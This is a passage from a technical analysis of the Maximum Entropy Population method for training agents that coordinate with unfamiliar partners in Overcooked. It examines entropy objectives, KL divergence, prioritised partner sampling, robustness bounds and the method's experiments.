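Maximum entropy is therefore a sound rule for a forecaster who wants to minimise worst-case log loss. It is less obviously right for choosing training partners, because log loss, unlike KL divergence, also counts the opponent's own randomness. Once the designer knows something about the opponent, the two criteria can favour different distributions. Suppose the opponent is known to play rock at least half the time. The distribution (½, ¼, ¼) then has the highest entropy and the smallest worst-case log loss, 1.040. Its worst-case KL divergence is 0.693, reached when the opponent always plays rock. The distribution (⅔, ⅙, ⅙) has the smallest possible worst-case KL divergence, 0.405. It is the mean policy of three opponents: one that always plays rock, one that mixes rock and paper evenly, and one that mixes rock and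 scissors evenly. The distribution that minimises worst-case KL divergence is thus still the mean of a population, but the range of plausible opponents determines it, and it doesn't have the highest entropy.

A final agent's reward also matters more than how well it predicts its partner. Suppose two cooks earn 3 points if both go to the top pot, 1 point if both go to the bottom pot, and nothing otherwise. The hardest partner goes to the top pot a quarter of the time, which limits the agent to an average of 0.75 points whatever it does. An agent that also goes to the top pot a quarter of the time averages 0.75 with any partner, while one that chooses evenly may average as little as 0.5. Grünwald and Dawid handle such cases by defining a separate entropy for each loss function, and the ordinary entropy that MEP uses is the one for log loss, which scores predictions.

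### How much entropy it takes to include every action

If a policy never takes one of the |A| actions, it spreads its probability over at most |A| − 1 of them, so its entropy is at most ln(|A| − 1). An entropy above this guarantees that the policy takes every action with positive probability. If the policy is the population's mean policy, then for each action, at least one member takes it at least as often as the mean does.

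For the six actions of Overcooked, the threshold is ln 5 = 1.609 and the maximum is ln 6 = 1.792, so a mean policy can reach about 90% of the maximum entropy and still leave an action out. Just above the threshold, the guarantee is weak. At an entropy of 1.70, the rarest action may have a probability of only 3.2%, and the worst-case KL divergence can be as high as 3.4, almost twice the value for uniform play. Zhao and colleagues measured population entropies between 0.84 and 1.46, all below the threshold, at the bonus weights they chose for their main experiments.

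Policy networks usually end in a softmax, which turns any scores into positive probabilities, so the populations probably gave every action some probability anyway. But training depends on how often actions occur and in what sequence.

### The direction of the divergence

Because KL divergence is non-negative, α ln Z is an upper limit on reward plus entropy for every policy, even one that always plays rock. Showing that a policy resembles the target requires the divergence to be small, which depends on how well training works.

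Maximum entropy learning minimises KL(learned‖target), which can be small even when the learned policy leaves out behaviour in the target, because it averages over what the learned policy does. Suppose people have ten equally common ways of playing a kitchen, and a population reproduces nine of them equally often. KL(learned‖target) is then ln(10/9) = 0.105, which is small, but KL(target‖learned) is infinite because one person in ten does something the population never does. If the population produces the tenth way once in a million episodes, KL(learned‖target) stays at about 0.105 and KL(target‖learned) falls only to 1.06.

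The divergence that measures coverage is therefore KL(co-player‖population), as in the minimax argument above. Minimising it requires samples of what co-players do. Behaviour cloning uses such samples, and fitting a network to people's recorded actions minimises KL(human‖model). MEP uses no human data, so it can't train on this divergence and maximises the population's entropy as a substitute.

### Populations that entropy cannot tell apart

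Three rock-paper-scissors players have a population entropy of 1.099 whether they all play uniformly at random or each always plays a different move. The two populations differ in how that total splits into average member entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the reward does not depend on the split.

In a single round, the split makes no difference to a final agent that maximises its average return. The agent does not know which member it faces, so its average payoff is its payoff against the mean policy, which is the same in both cases. Over ten rounds against the same member, the split matters, because an agent with a memory can recognise a specialist after one round and win the other nine. Against a uniform player, it averages 0 whatever it does. Only the specialists give it practice in identifying its opponent and responding to it.

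In MEP, the game's reward can favour members with different habits over members that act at random, even when the population entropy is the same. Suppose two cooks must choose the same pot. Each member trains with a copy of itself, so two members that each commit to a different pot earn twice the reward of two members that choose at random. This is an argument for MEP over a plain entropy bonus, but it applies only where partners need to coordinate. If a cook can pick up either of two equally near onions without affecting its partner, the objective has the same value for two cooks with different habits as for two cooks that choose at random.

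Giving each member a bonus for the entropy of its own policy can even remove the differences between members. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in cooperative games where each agent sees only part of the state, idealised gradient training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point when the entropy coefficient is above some finite value. In the paper's smallest example, two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. With a coefficient of 1.0 or less, some training runs settled on the first action and others on the second, and players from runs that had settled on different actions scored −2 together. At 1.2 and above, every run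 learned the same policy, which favours the third action.

Forkel and colleagues want separate training runs to produce similar policies, because agents from different runs can then cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained by a standard method with an entropy coefficient of 0.05 played almost as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. In a population meant to be varied, the same result would amount to training one member several times.

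The theorem does not carry over directly to MEP, which rewards the entropy of the mean policy and adds this bonus to the reward, so members also seek out states where they can collect it later. Forkel and colleagues construct a game in which adding the bonus to the reward leaves two incompatible solutions, however large the coefficient is. The collapse also does not always happen in practice. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports a sweep of entropy coefficients in three games. In a card game, even at a coefficient of 100,000, agents from different runs did worse together than agents from the same run. In a newer version of Overcooked, the gap closed only after the agents had become much worse with their own partners.

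### Averaging state by state

The MEP objective can overstate how varied the population's behaviour is, because the mean policy in effect draws a new member at every step, whereas in a real population the same member plays the whole episode.

A maze with two forks in a row, leading to four rooms, gives a simple example. One member of a two-member population always turns left and the other always turns right. The mean policy turns left with probability ½ in every state, so its entropy is ln 2 per move, and the entropy term in the MEP objective totals 2 ln 2 = 1.386 nats over the two moves. But the members take only two routes, left-left and right-right, each half the time, so the entropy of the population's behaviour is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The objective's entropy is higher because the mean policy also takes left-right and right-left, which neither member does.

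The discrepancy grows with the length of the game. The entropy of a population's trajectories equals the average entropy of its members' trajectories plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the members' trajectory distributions, which cannot exceed ln n for n members. In a population of five, differences between members can therefore add at most ln 5 = 1.609 nats over an episode of any length. Yet five deterministic members that take five different actions in every state would receive an average bonus of 1.609 at each of Overcooked's 400 steps, or about 644 over the episode, before multiplying by α.

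In game theory, the correct average of two strategies is equivalent to choosing one of them at random before each game begins, as *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) explains for fictitious self-play. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) gives the general theorem for games with perfect recall, in which players never forget what they knew or did. In these games, any random choice among strategies is equivalent to a single strategy that randomises move by move. In the maze, that single strategy turns left or right at random at the first fork and repeats its choice at the second, so its two moves have entropies of ln 2 and 0.

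Such a strategy weights each member by how likely it is to have reached the current situation, much as Cohen and colleagues do in their mixture. It may also need memory. In Overcooked, the state does not show how the cooks got where they are, so a policy that depends only on the state can't select which member's behaviour to continue.

*Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) instead measures diversity over whole trajectories, using a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the maze, this divergence is zero for two copies of the same member and ln 2 for the left-turner and right-turner. Zhao and colleagues object that estimating its gradient requires weights computed over entire trajectories, which can make the variance of the estimate unbounded. MEP avoids such weights by measuring diversity one action at a time.

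### Positive probability is not practice

A member that chooses uniformly among Overcooked's six actions can, in principle, do anything a person might do, but it produces any particular sequence of ten actions with probability 1/6¹⁰, or about once in 60 million tries. Ten actions is a short sequence for a cook who has to fetch an onion, carry it to a pot and come back. Zhao and colleagues trained each member of their population for 11 million steps, in which a uniform player would produce a given ten-action sequence about 0.18 times on average.

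Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, analyse how many episodes an agent needs to reproduce a target trajectory that it cannot see. If its policy produces that trajectory with probability π, the expected wait is 1/π episodes, and a policy that never produces it waits forever. A random policy can avoid the infinite wait but still have a very long one. They find that the average wait is shortest when the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the square root of the chance that it is the target. If 80% of targets are of one kind and 20% of another, the best policy produces them ⅔ and ⅓ of the time, for an average wait of 1.8 episodes. Splitting evenly or matching the 80–20 split gives an average wait of 2.

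An analogous rule for a population would spread practice over the behaviours that co-players might plausibly show, with extra weight on the rare ones. Spreading probability over actions is very different, because nearly all random action sequences look nothing like how anyone cooks. A specialist that follows a plausible plan in every episode gives the final agent far more practice with that plan than a player that chooses actions uniformly at random.

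### The guarantee for human partners

Zhao and colleagues offer one result that links the population to people. It uses a strict notion of closeness. Policy π₁ is ε-close to policy π₂ if, in every state and for every action,

|π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s) − 1| < ε.

Suppose a human policy π_H is ε-close to one member of the population, and let C be the final agent's lowest expected return with any member. Then, in an episode of T steps, the final agent's expected return with the human is greater than C(1 − ε)ᵀ. To be ε-close with ε = 0.01, the human must go to the top pot between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time if that member goes there half the time.

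In the proof, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the environment's, the final agent's and the partner's probabilities. Replacing the population member with the human changes only the partner's T factors, and each keeps at least 1 − ε of its value. Every trajectory therefore keeps at least (1 − ε)ᵀ of its probability. Multiplying each trajectory's probability by its return and summing over all trajectories gives the result.

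That last step requires returns that are never negative, since a negative return reverses the inequality. Overcooked satisfies this, but rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 and −1 does not. The lemma also assumes that the person acts only on the current state, without remembering or adapting to the agent during the episode, and that the person's policy is close to the member's even in states they never reach together. The bound is informative only if ε is less than 1.

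The bound is very loose over long episodes. With ε = 0.01 and T = 400, the factor is 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018. A final agent that earns at least 200 points with every member is then guaranteed only 3.6 points with the person, less than a fifth of the points for one soup. The person's action probabilities would have to be within 0.17% of the member's to guarantee half of C.

Much of the looseness comes from the method of proof, and using KL divergence gives a tighter bound. If two policies are ε-close, the KL divergence between them is less than ε² in every state, so over an episode the divergences add up to less than Tε², which is 0.04 here. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most √(0.04/2) ≈ 0.14 between playing with the member and playing with the human. If no pair of cooks can score more than 300 points, swapping the member for the human lowers the final agent's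 expected score by at most 0.14 × 300, or about 42 points. This bound also holds with negative payoffs, provided they are bounded. It requires KL(human‖member), the direction that measures coverage, to be small on average over the states that the human and the agent reach.

Neither bound connects closeness with entropy. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the population is diverse and representative enough to contain a close match, and high population entropy doesn't ensure that it does. For example, if the population is the three rock-paper-scissors specialists and a person plays uniformly, the person's policy is exactly the mean policy and population entropy is at its maximum, but no member is ε-close to the person for any ε below 1. The same problem arises with three uniform players and a person who always plays rock. Covering every policy becomes infeasible as the number of states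 grows. A game with ten states and six actions has about 60 million deterministic policies, and a population of five can contain at most five of them.

### Robustness results for entropy bonuses

There is a stronger theory for a single policy trained with a bonus for its own entropy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that reward plus entropy equals the policy's return under the least favourable reward function in a certain set. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the adversary does when it has a budget ε for changing the rewards. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the closeness lemma.) The worst reward for a policy π is

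r(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) − ε.

Apart from the constant ε, this is MEP's modified reward with the agent's own policy in place of the mean policy. The adversary reduces the reward most for the actions the policy favours. At α = 1, it lowers the expected reward of a uniform rock-paper-scissors player by ε, and that of a player with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) by ε + 0.460, where 0.460 is the second player's KL divergence from uniform.

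A change of partner is closer to a change in the environment's dynamics than to a change in reward. Zhao and colleagues note that, to one agent, the other is part of the environment. Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on the worst-case return under changes in dynamics, but it requires training on a pessimistic reward based on the logarithm of the original one. The set of dynamics that the bound covers grows with the policy's entropy, and they stress that robustness appears only with relatively large entropy coefficients.

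This does not give MEP a guarantee, because it concerns the entropy of the agent that faces the change, whereas MEP maximises the entropy of the agents that the final agent trains with. The set of dynamics is also a poor match for new partners, because the measure of how far the dynamics have changed becomes infinite when something that used to happen becomes impossible. A partner who occasionally does something new can fall inside the set, but a partner who has switched entirely from the top pot to the bottom one falls outside it.

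Ashlag and colleagues prove a more general limit. No bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can turn the ordinary return into the exact worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics, unless the bonus is always zero. If every action earns the same reward, altering the dynamics does not change the return, so the bonus must be zero. Since the bonus does not depend on the reward, it must then be zero for every other reward too. Entropy is a bonus of this kind, so although it can provide lower bounds on what an agent earns with unfamiliar co-players, it cannot give the exact worst case, which depends on the game's rewards.

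An entropy bonus can also do harm. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example, with entropy weight α = 1, in which an agent chooses between two states. In the good state, the middle tenth of the possible actions earns 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. Counting entropy, the good state is worth ln(0.2e) = −0.61 and the bad one ln(2/e) = −0.31, because in the bad state the agent can take any action without lowering its reward. Soft actor-critic, a standard maximum entropy method, learned to choose the bad state, while a method that maximised reward alone chose the good one. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated quadrotor, which soft actor-critic could not learn to fly once the physics became realistic.

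Population entropy is less vulnerable, because members can each be precise and still differ from one another. But in a state where only one action works, every competent member takes it, so the mean policy has no entropy there. The entropy bonus then pushes members away from such states, and the population may lack partners who are good at the parts of a job that require precision.

### Choosing which distribution to spread out

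The maze with two forks shows how much depends on whose entropy one maximises. The table compares the population of a left-turner and a right-turner with a population of two members who both turn at random. All figures are totals for the two moves, in nats.

| Quantity | Left-turner and right-turner | Two random members |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one member's policy (average) | 0 | 1.386 |
| Entropy of the joint policy of a member and its copy | 0 | 2.773 |
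| Population entropy | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Entropy of the room reached | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of trajectories | 0.693 | 0 |

Rewarding the entropy of an individual policy, or of the joint policy, favours members that act randomly. Population entropy is the same for a population of random policies and a pair of policies with different habits. Only rewarding divergence between trajectories favours the pair with different habits.

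The entropy of visited states also favours the random members here, but the maze is unusually easy to explore. In a kitchen, a cook who acts at random almost never reaches a state with a finished soup, and a bonus for rare states would push some members to cook. Ashlag and colleagues tested this kind of bonus in a grid world where agents learned to reach a goal in an empty room. When a large wall was then added, agents trained with bonuses for both state and action entropy reached the goal much more often than agents trained with the action bonus alone. When small obstacles were scattered around the room instead, the action bonus alone did slightly better. According to Ashlag and colleagues, action entropy adds noise around one preferred route, while state entropy spreads the agent over several.

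Eysenbach and Levine (2021) found that action entropy alone often got a robot arm past an obstacle it had not met in training. In a similar pushing task, Ashlag and colleagues found action entropy fragile. The difference may lie in the strength of the bonus, since they allowed only coefficients that reduced performance in the original task by less than 5%. State entropy takes many episodes to estimate, and in their experiments its advantage largely disappeared when the agent had only four episodes for each estimate.

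The average of the members' state distributions is ambiguous in the same way as the mean policy. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, study teams of agents that explore together, such as robots searching a collapsed building. They prove that the entropy of the team's average state distribution is at least the average of the agents' own entropies and exceeds the largest of them by at most the logarithm of the number of agents. A high entropy for the average distribution can mean that the robots have divided the building between them or that each wanders through all of it.

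The divergence between trajectories also has a weakness, because any difference that an observer can always detect gives the maximum value of ln 2. Two cooks with the same plan, one of whom takes a pointless step to the left at the start, score as highly as two cooks who use different pots, even though the final agent needs a separate response to each cook only in the second pair.

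## The training method and its authors' experiments

MEP first uses the entropy reward to train a population of five members, then trains the final agent with those members as partners. Zhao and colleagues posted the method in December 2021 and published a revised version at a conference in 2023, so they compare it only with rival methods from those years.

### Training the population

The first stage repeats four steps:

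1. Pick one of the five members at random, with equal chances.
2. Let it play with a copy of itself in the partner's place.
3. For each action it takes, add the entropy bonus, −α ln π̄(a|s), to the game's reward. Here π̄ is the mean policy of all five members.
4. Update the member's policy to raise the total.

In the Overcooked experiments, each member's turn lasts 40,000 steps, or 100 episodes. The updates use proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Random play almost never delivers a soup, so members also earn small extra points for useful moves such as putting an onion in a pot. These points shrink to zero over the first 5 million steps.

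The weight α is 0.01 in four of the five kitchens and 0.04 in Forced Coordination, where a wall separates the cooks. Suppose that in some state four members press "interact" 90% of the time and move left 2% of the time, while the fifth does the reverse. At α = 0.01, the fifth member gets about 0.016 points for moving left, and the others get about 0.003 for pressing "interact". A soup is worth 20 points, so the bonus on any single step only slightly favours the less common action.

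When the population finishes training, Zhao and colleagues keep a beginner, a middle and the best version of each member, which gives the final agent 15 partners. They took this idea from Fictitious Co-Play, and it supplies weak partners regardless of the entropy reward.

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* criticises fixed population-wide objectives, including MEP's, because the overall score can rise while the members get no better at working together. This hardly matters for the members, since only the final agent will play with them. But the final agent has a similar problem, because its average score over the 15 partners can rise while its score with some of them stays low.

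### Training the final agent

Zhao and colleagues deal with this problem by giving the final agent more practice with the partners it does badly with. They rank the n partners by the agent's current score with each. The partner with the highest score gets rank 1 and the one with the lowest gets rank n. The chance of drawing partner i is then

p(i) = rank(i)^β / Σⱼ rank(j)^β.

At β = 0 every partner is equally likely to be drawn, and as β grows the draw concentrates on the hardest partner. Zhao and colleagues use β = 3. Favouring difficult co-players comes from the StarCraft II league of Vinyals and colleagues, who designed the method for opponents. Zhao and colleagues use ranks for stability, following Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. Weighting each partner directly by the inverse of its score would give infinite weight to any partner with whom the agent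 never delivers a soup.

A small example shows why this approximates maximising the minimum. Two cooks earn 3 points if they choose the same pot and nothing otherwise. Four partners always go to the top pot and a fifth always goes to the bottom one. The final agent cannot tell the partners apart, so it goes to the top pot with the same probability p with all of them. On average it earns 3p with each of the four and 3(1 − p) with the fifth.

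If the agent meets all five partners equally often, its average score rises with p, so it learns always to use the top pot. This earns 2.4 points on average but nothing with the fifth partner. With β = 3, the fifth partner is the hardest whenever p is above ½ and appears in 125/225, or 56%, of the practice games, so the agent gains by going to the bottom pot more often. Once p drops below ½, the other four become the hardest partners, and the agent gains by using the top pot more often. It ends up near p = ½, where it earns 1.5 points with every partner, the highest possible minimum.

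The agent does better with the fifth partner but scores 0.9 points less on average. That trade is worthwhile if the people it will meet are as likely to resemble the fifth partner as the common ones, but not if the population's proportions are about right. In Overcooked the loss should be smaller, because the agent sees where its partner is heading and can adjust. But the network that Zhao and colleagues describe has no memory, so the agent can't use what its partner did earlier in the episode unless the effects are still visible in the kitchen.

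The strength of the effect also depends on β and the number of partners. At β = 2, the fifth partner would get only 45% of the games, and the agent would keep ignoring it. With 15 partners and β = 3, the hardest one would get just 23%. In this example, the agent would therefore ignore a single partner with an unusual habit, but not three partners with the same habit, because together they would get at least 58% of the games.

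Zhao and colleagues prove a result for the extreme case in which the agent always practises with its hardest partner. If the scores change smoothly with the network's parameters, the steps are small enough and training converges, the agent ends up near a local maximum of its worst score. They then conclude that its worst score is at least as high as that of the best agent trained with uniform sampling. This does not follow, because the agent trained with uniform sampling might be near a higher local maximum of the worst score.

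Low scores are also an imperfect way to find hard partners. A score can be low because the agent has not learned the partner's habits, or because the partner is so bad that no agent could do better with it. The final agent probably scores lowest with the five beginners, in which case they take up 79% of its practice games. Some of that practice is valuable, since Fictitious Co-Play did much worse without its early and middle snapshots. But in Forced Coordination neither cook can make a soup alone, so an agent can learn very little from a partner that never passes it anything.

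### A one-step game

The first experiment uses a single-step game from Lupu and colleagues. One player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number of points in the chosen cell. Rows 1 and 2 each give 1 point in column 1. Each row from 3 to 10 gives 1 point in the column with the same number and 0.02 in the neighbouring columns within columns 3 to 10. All other cells are worth 0.

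Two players who learn together can earn the full point by settling on any of nine columns. If separate training runs settled on the nine equally often, players from different runs would earn only about 0.11 together. Column 1 is the natural choice for coordinating because it is the best answer to two rows. A population that uses all ten rows equally, and answers each with its best column, chooses column 1 twice as often as any other. The best response to this population is column 1 for one player and row 1 or 2 for the other, and separately trained agents that learn these responses earn the full point together.

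Zhao and colleagues compared MEP with trajectory diversity, the method of Lupu and colleagues. MEP's final agents learned faster, both with copies of themselves and with agents from other runs, at every setting of trajectory diversity that they tried. But the game suits MEP because each episode is one action long. Averaging the population's members state by state is then the same as averaging their whole behaviour, so the main objection to population entropy does not arise.

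### Five kitchens and a cloned partner

The main experiment uses the five Overcooked kitchens of Carroll and colleagues. In Cramped Room the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook has a separate area, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter. In Coordination Ring they must agree on a direction of travel. In Forced Coordination one cook must hand ingredients to the other, and in Counter Circuit passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

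The test partner is a network that Carroll and colleagues call the human proxy. They collected 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the games in half, and trained one model on each half by behaviour cloning. The human proxy is the second model, which they kept for testing only. Each method's final agent plays 400-step episodes with the proxy, and Zhao and colleagues average the results over five random seeds. They also swap the starting positions, which matters where the two cooks have different jobs.

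Zhao and colleagues compared MEP with five other methods. Self-play uses no population. Carroll and colleagues' version of population-based training trains three agents with one another and periodically replaces the weakest with a copy of the strongest, slightly changing the copy's training settings. This copying tends to make the group more alike. Despite its name, MEP has no such replacement step. For the third method, trajectory diversity, Zhao and colleagues tried three values of the discounting setting and reported the best result. They tried Fictitious Co-Play with populations of 5 and 10 and reported the result for 10, which was better. The fifth method rewards population diversity directly, instead of the lower bound on it that MEP uses.

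With the proxy, MEP scored higher than all five in every kitchen. The size of the lead is hard to state because Zhao and colleagues published the scores as a bar chart without exact figures, on a scale that ends at 120 points, or six soups. They also describe the error bars as standard errors in the main text but as standard deviations in an appendix. With five seeds, a standard deviation is more than twice the standard error.

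The win over Fictitious Co-Play is the most informative because that method also keeps early versions of its members. MEP did better with half as many members, which is a real saving. It does not show that MEP would beat Fictitious Co-Play at full size. Strouse and colleagues varied the population in their own version of the game and measured soups delivered with a cloned human:

| Members | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
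|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups per episode | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 |

The gains level off at about 32 members, so a population of 10 probably loses about a tenth of the performance the method can reach. Strouse and colleagues also trained each member for a billion steps and used networks with memory.

Agents trained directly on population diversity did worse than agents trained on its lower bound. This fits the paper's argument that an unbounded reward destabilises training. It would also fit a simpler explanation, which is that beyond a certain point, making the members' action probabilities more different gives the final agent nothing useful to learn. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

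### Removing one component at a time

Two ablations each remove one part of MEP to test what each stage contributes. The first sets α = 0, which trains the population without the entropy reward, and the second sets β = 0, which draws partners evenly. Both versions scored lower with the proxy than the full method, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that MEP needs both parts for its best performance.

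With α = 0, the first stage is just self-play run five times, so that ablation is five-member Fictitious Co-Play with prioritised sampling. Removing prioritised sampling as well gives ordinary five-member Fictitious Co-Play, which Zhao and colleagues tested when they compared population sizes. Their experiments therefore include all four combinations of using or omitting the entropy reward and prioritised sampling. This is a better design than in most papers on the subject, and it makes it fairly credible that the entropy reward helped with this partner.

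How it did so is less clear, because the reward barely changed the population's entropy at the weight they chose.

### What the entropy weight does

Zhao and colleagues trained populations at eight values of α and recorded the population entropy when the game score was highest. The maximum possible entropy is ln 6 ≈ 1.792.

| Kitchen | α = 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
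| Cramped Room | 0.971 | 1.031 | 0.949 | 1.057 | 1.029 | 1.134 | 1.194 | 1.127 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.120 | 1.051 | 1.075 | 1.139 | 1.074 | 1.203 | 1.353 | 1.364 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.840 | 0.947 | 1.028 | 1.122 | 0.996 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.970 | 0.858 | 0.889 | 1.079 | 1.093 | 0.957 | 1.460 | 1.703 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.988 | 1.152 | 1.038 | 1.151 | 1.171 | 1.715 | 1.791 | 1.791 |

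Zhao and colleagues see a general upward trend in entropy as α increases, and this holds at the larger weights. Of the 35 entries with a positive α, 27 are higher than the α = 0 entry for the same kitchen. But the rise is uneven. In Forced Coordination, entropy falls from 1.093 to 0.957 when α goes from 0.02 to 0.03, then jumps to 1.460. Each entry is a single number with no measure of spread, so small differences may be noise.

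At α = 0.01, the usual setting, the average entropy over the five kitchens is 1.053, against 0.985 with no bonus. An even choice among k actions has an entropy of ln k, so this is like going from 2.7 equally likely actions to 2.9. In Coordination Ring the entropy is lower with the bonus than without it, so higher entropy at the end of training can't explain the ablation gain in that kitchen, if the gain is real. The bonus may have helped by changing how the members explored, or by making the early and middle versions more varied, which the table does not measure.

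All five entropies at this weight, from 0.840 to 1.151, are below the 1.609 that would guarantee that the mean policy uses every action.

In Counter Circuit, the entropy at α = 0.04 and 0.05 is 1.791, so the mean policy is almost exactly uniform. It is far more plausible that all five members play nearly at random than that they play purposefully. Purposeful members could produce the same mean if each chose a different favourite action five times in six and otherwise took the one action that no member favours. But they would have to disagree in this way in practically every state, including those where only one action makes sense, such as standing at a pot with the last onion. The figures come from the moment of the best game score, so these populations apparently never did better than when they were acting nearly at random.

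This population is unlikely to be the one that scores best under the objective. At α = 0.05, raising entropy from 0.988 to 1.791 adds about 16 points of bonus to a member's average episode, which is less than one soup is worth. A population that kept the lower entropy and delivered a single soup per episode would score higher. More likely, the members never learned to deliver one. They receive the bonus at every step, whereas a soup takes three onions, 20 steps of cooking and a trip to the counter, and the extra points for intermediate moves fade. The damage appears in the two kitchens that call for passing things across a counter, which fits this explanation. Even the weight Zhao and colleagues chose for Forced Coordination, 0.04, makes the Counter Circuit population nearly random.

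So the entropy is a poor measure of how good the population is as a set of partners. Five random players are effectively one partner, which the saved beginners already supply. The table does not split the entropy into randomness within members and differences between them, which a designer would want to know. In the videos Zhao and colleagues describe, the two cooks moved in step without the bonus, and the five pairs followed similar routes. With the bonus, their routes varied more, but one cook also dropped an onion in a random spot and passed two plates in a row, so some of the extra variety looks like error.

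A small α has the opposite limitation. A member's expected bonus is at most ln 6 + ln 5 = 3.40 per step, as the derivation showed. At α = 0.01 that is at most 13.6 points over an episode, which can't make up for a plan that loses the pair even one soup per episode. The reward can therefore spread members over plans that score about equally well, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise, but it can't produce a competent cook with different aims. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* makes this objection to every population whose members all maximise the game's reward. At α = 0.04 the limit rises to 54 points, but members can then earn the bonus more easily by acting randomly where mistakes lose few points than by developing an unusual plan.

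In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Yan, Guo and colleagues train an agent without a population. Its partner mixes the agent's own policy, for skill, with a random policy, for variety, and the balance between them is set by hand. This partner takes little compute to produce, but it has no consistent behaviour of its own, whereas an MEP member can keep to one route for a whole episode.

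### What a single cloned partner can test

The proxy allows a fair comparison of methods because it is the same for all of them, is built from human games that none of them trained on, and can easily be rerun. But each kitchen has only one proxy, so a high score shows only that the final agent copes with one way of playing, while the argument for MEP is that its agents cope with many.

The way Carroll and colleagues built the proxy narrows the test further. They discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone, which removed the weakest players. They trained five versions of each model and picked one by hand, choosing a proxy that scored slightly above the model used for training. When the proxy stays in the same place for three steps, it takes a random action. Paired with a copy of itself, it usually does about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric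 Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where α matters most. Unlike people, the proxy never adapts to its partner during a game.

A single network fitted to several people as a human proxy has the same flaw as the mean policy, since it may mix their habits from step to step. A final agent trained with erratic partners could do well with this proxy for reasons that have little to do with human habits.

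The measured benefit of a training choice can depend heavily on the test partner. Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play with a model trained to imitate human play, with 60 unfamiliar self-play agents of varied skill, and with untrained agents. Dropping the early and middle snapshots from the training population cut deliveries by 56% with the human model, 38% with the self-play agents and 88% with the untrained agents. Zhao and colleagues' ablations in Overcooked used only a human model as the test partner.

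## Theories that measure diversity by payoffs and best responses

MEP treats two co-players as different when they choose different actions. Other theories, developed mostly for opponents, compare players by the scores they earn against others or by the response that works best against them.

### Cycles and policy-space response oracles

Variety among opponents is useless in some games. For example, if every player has a skill rating and the payoff is the difference between the two ratings, the best response is the same against everyone, so one training opponent is as good as another. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic instead, and every win against one opponent comes with a loss against another. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any such game is the sum of a part like the rating game and a cyclic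 part, which is the only part that requires a diverse population.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method of Lanctot and colleagues, builds a population for such games. Each round has four steps:

1. Play every member of one player's population against every member of the other's, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a move is the choice of a member for the whole episode. Solve it, usually for an equilibrium, to get a mixture of members for each player.
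3. Use reinforcement learning to train a best response to the opponent's mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

The procedure stops when no new policy gains anything. Its behaviour depends on the rule in step 2. If the rule puts all the weight on the newest member, the policies cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors, and if it weights all members equally, the procedure is fictitious play. PSRO outputs a mixture over its population, and the player draws a member from it before each game, but MEP discards its population once the final agent has trained against it.

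### Comparing policies by actions or by payoffs

Step 3 may produce a policy that contributes little to the population, so many researchers add a diversity bonus to the payoff there. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, divide these bonuses into two kinds. Behavioural diversity compares how often policies visit each state and take each action. In a one-step game this reduces to a divergence between action probabilities, so population entropy measures behavioural diversity. Response diversity compares payoffs against a set of opponents. Liu, Jia and colleagues argue that behavioural diversity alone is a poor measure, because a slight change of policy can greatly change the payoff, as in a maze.

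Behaviour can also change completely without affecting the score. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action, left-handed scissors, which works exactly like ordinary scissors. A player who always plays ordinary scissors and one who always plays left-handed scissors get the same payoff against every opponent, but the KL divergence between their policies is infinite because they have no action in common.

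This affects any method that maximises entropy over actions. The uniform policy has the highest entropy, ln 4 = 1.386, which makes it the best hedge for predicting actions. But it plays some kind of scissors half the time, so an opponent who always plays rock beats it by 0.25 a round on average. An unbeatable policy plays rock and paper a third of the time each and divides the last third between the two kinds of scissors, which gives it a lower entropy of 1.330.

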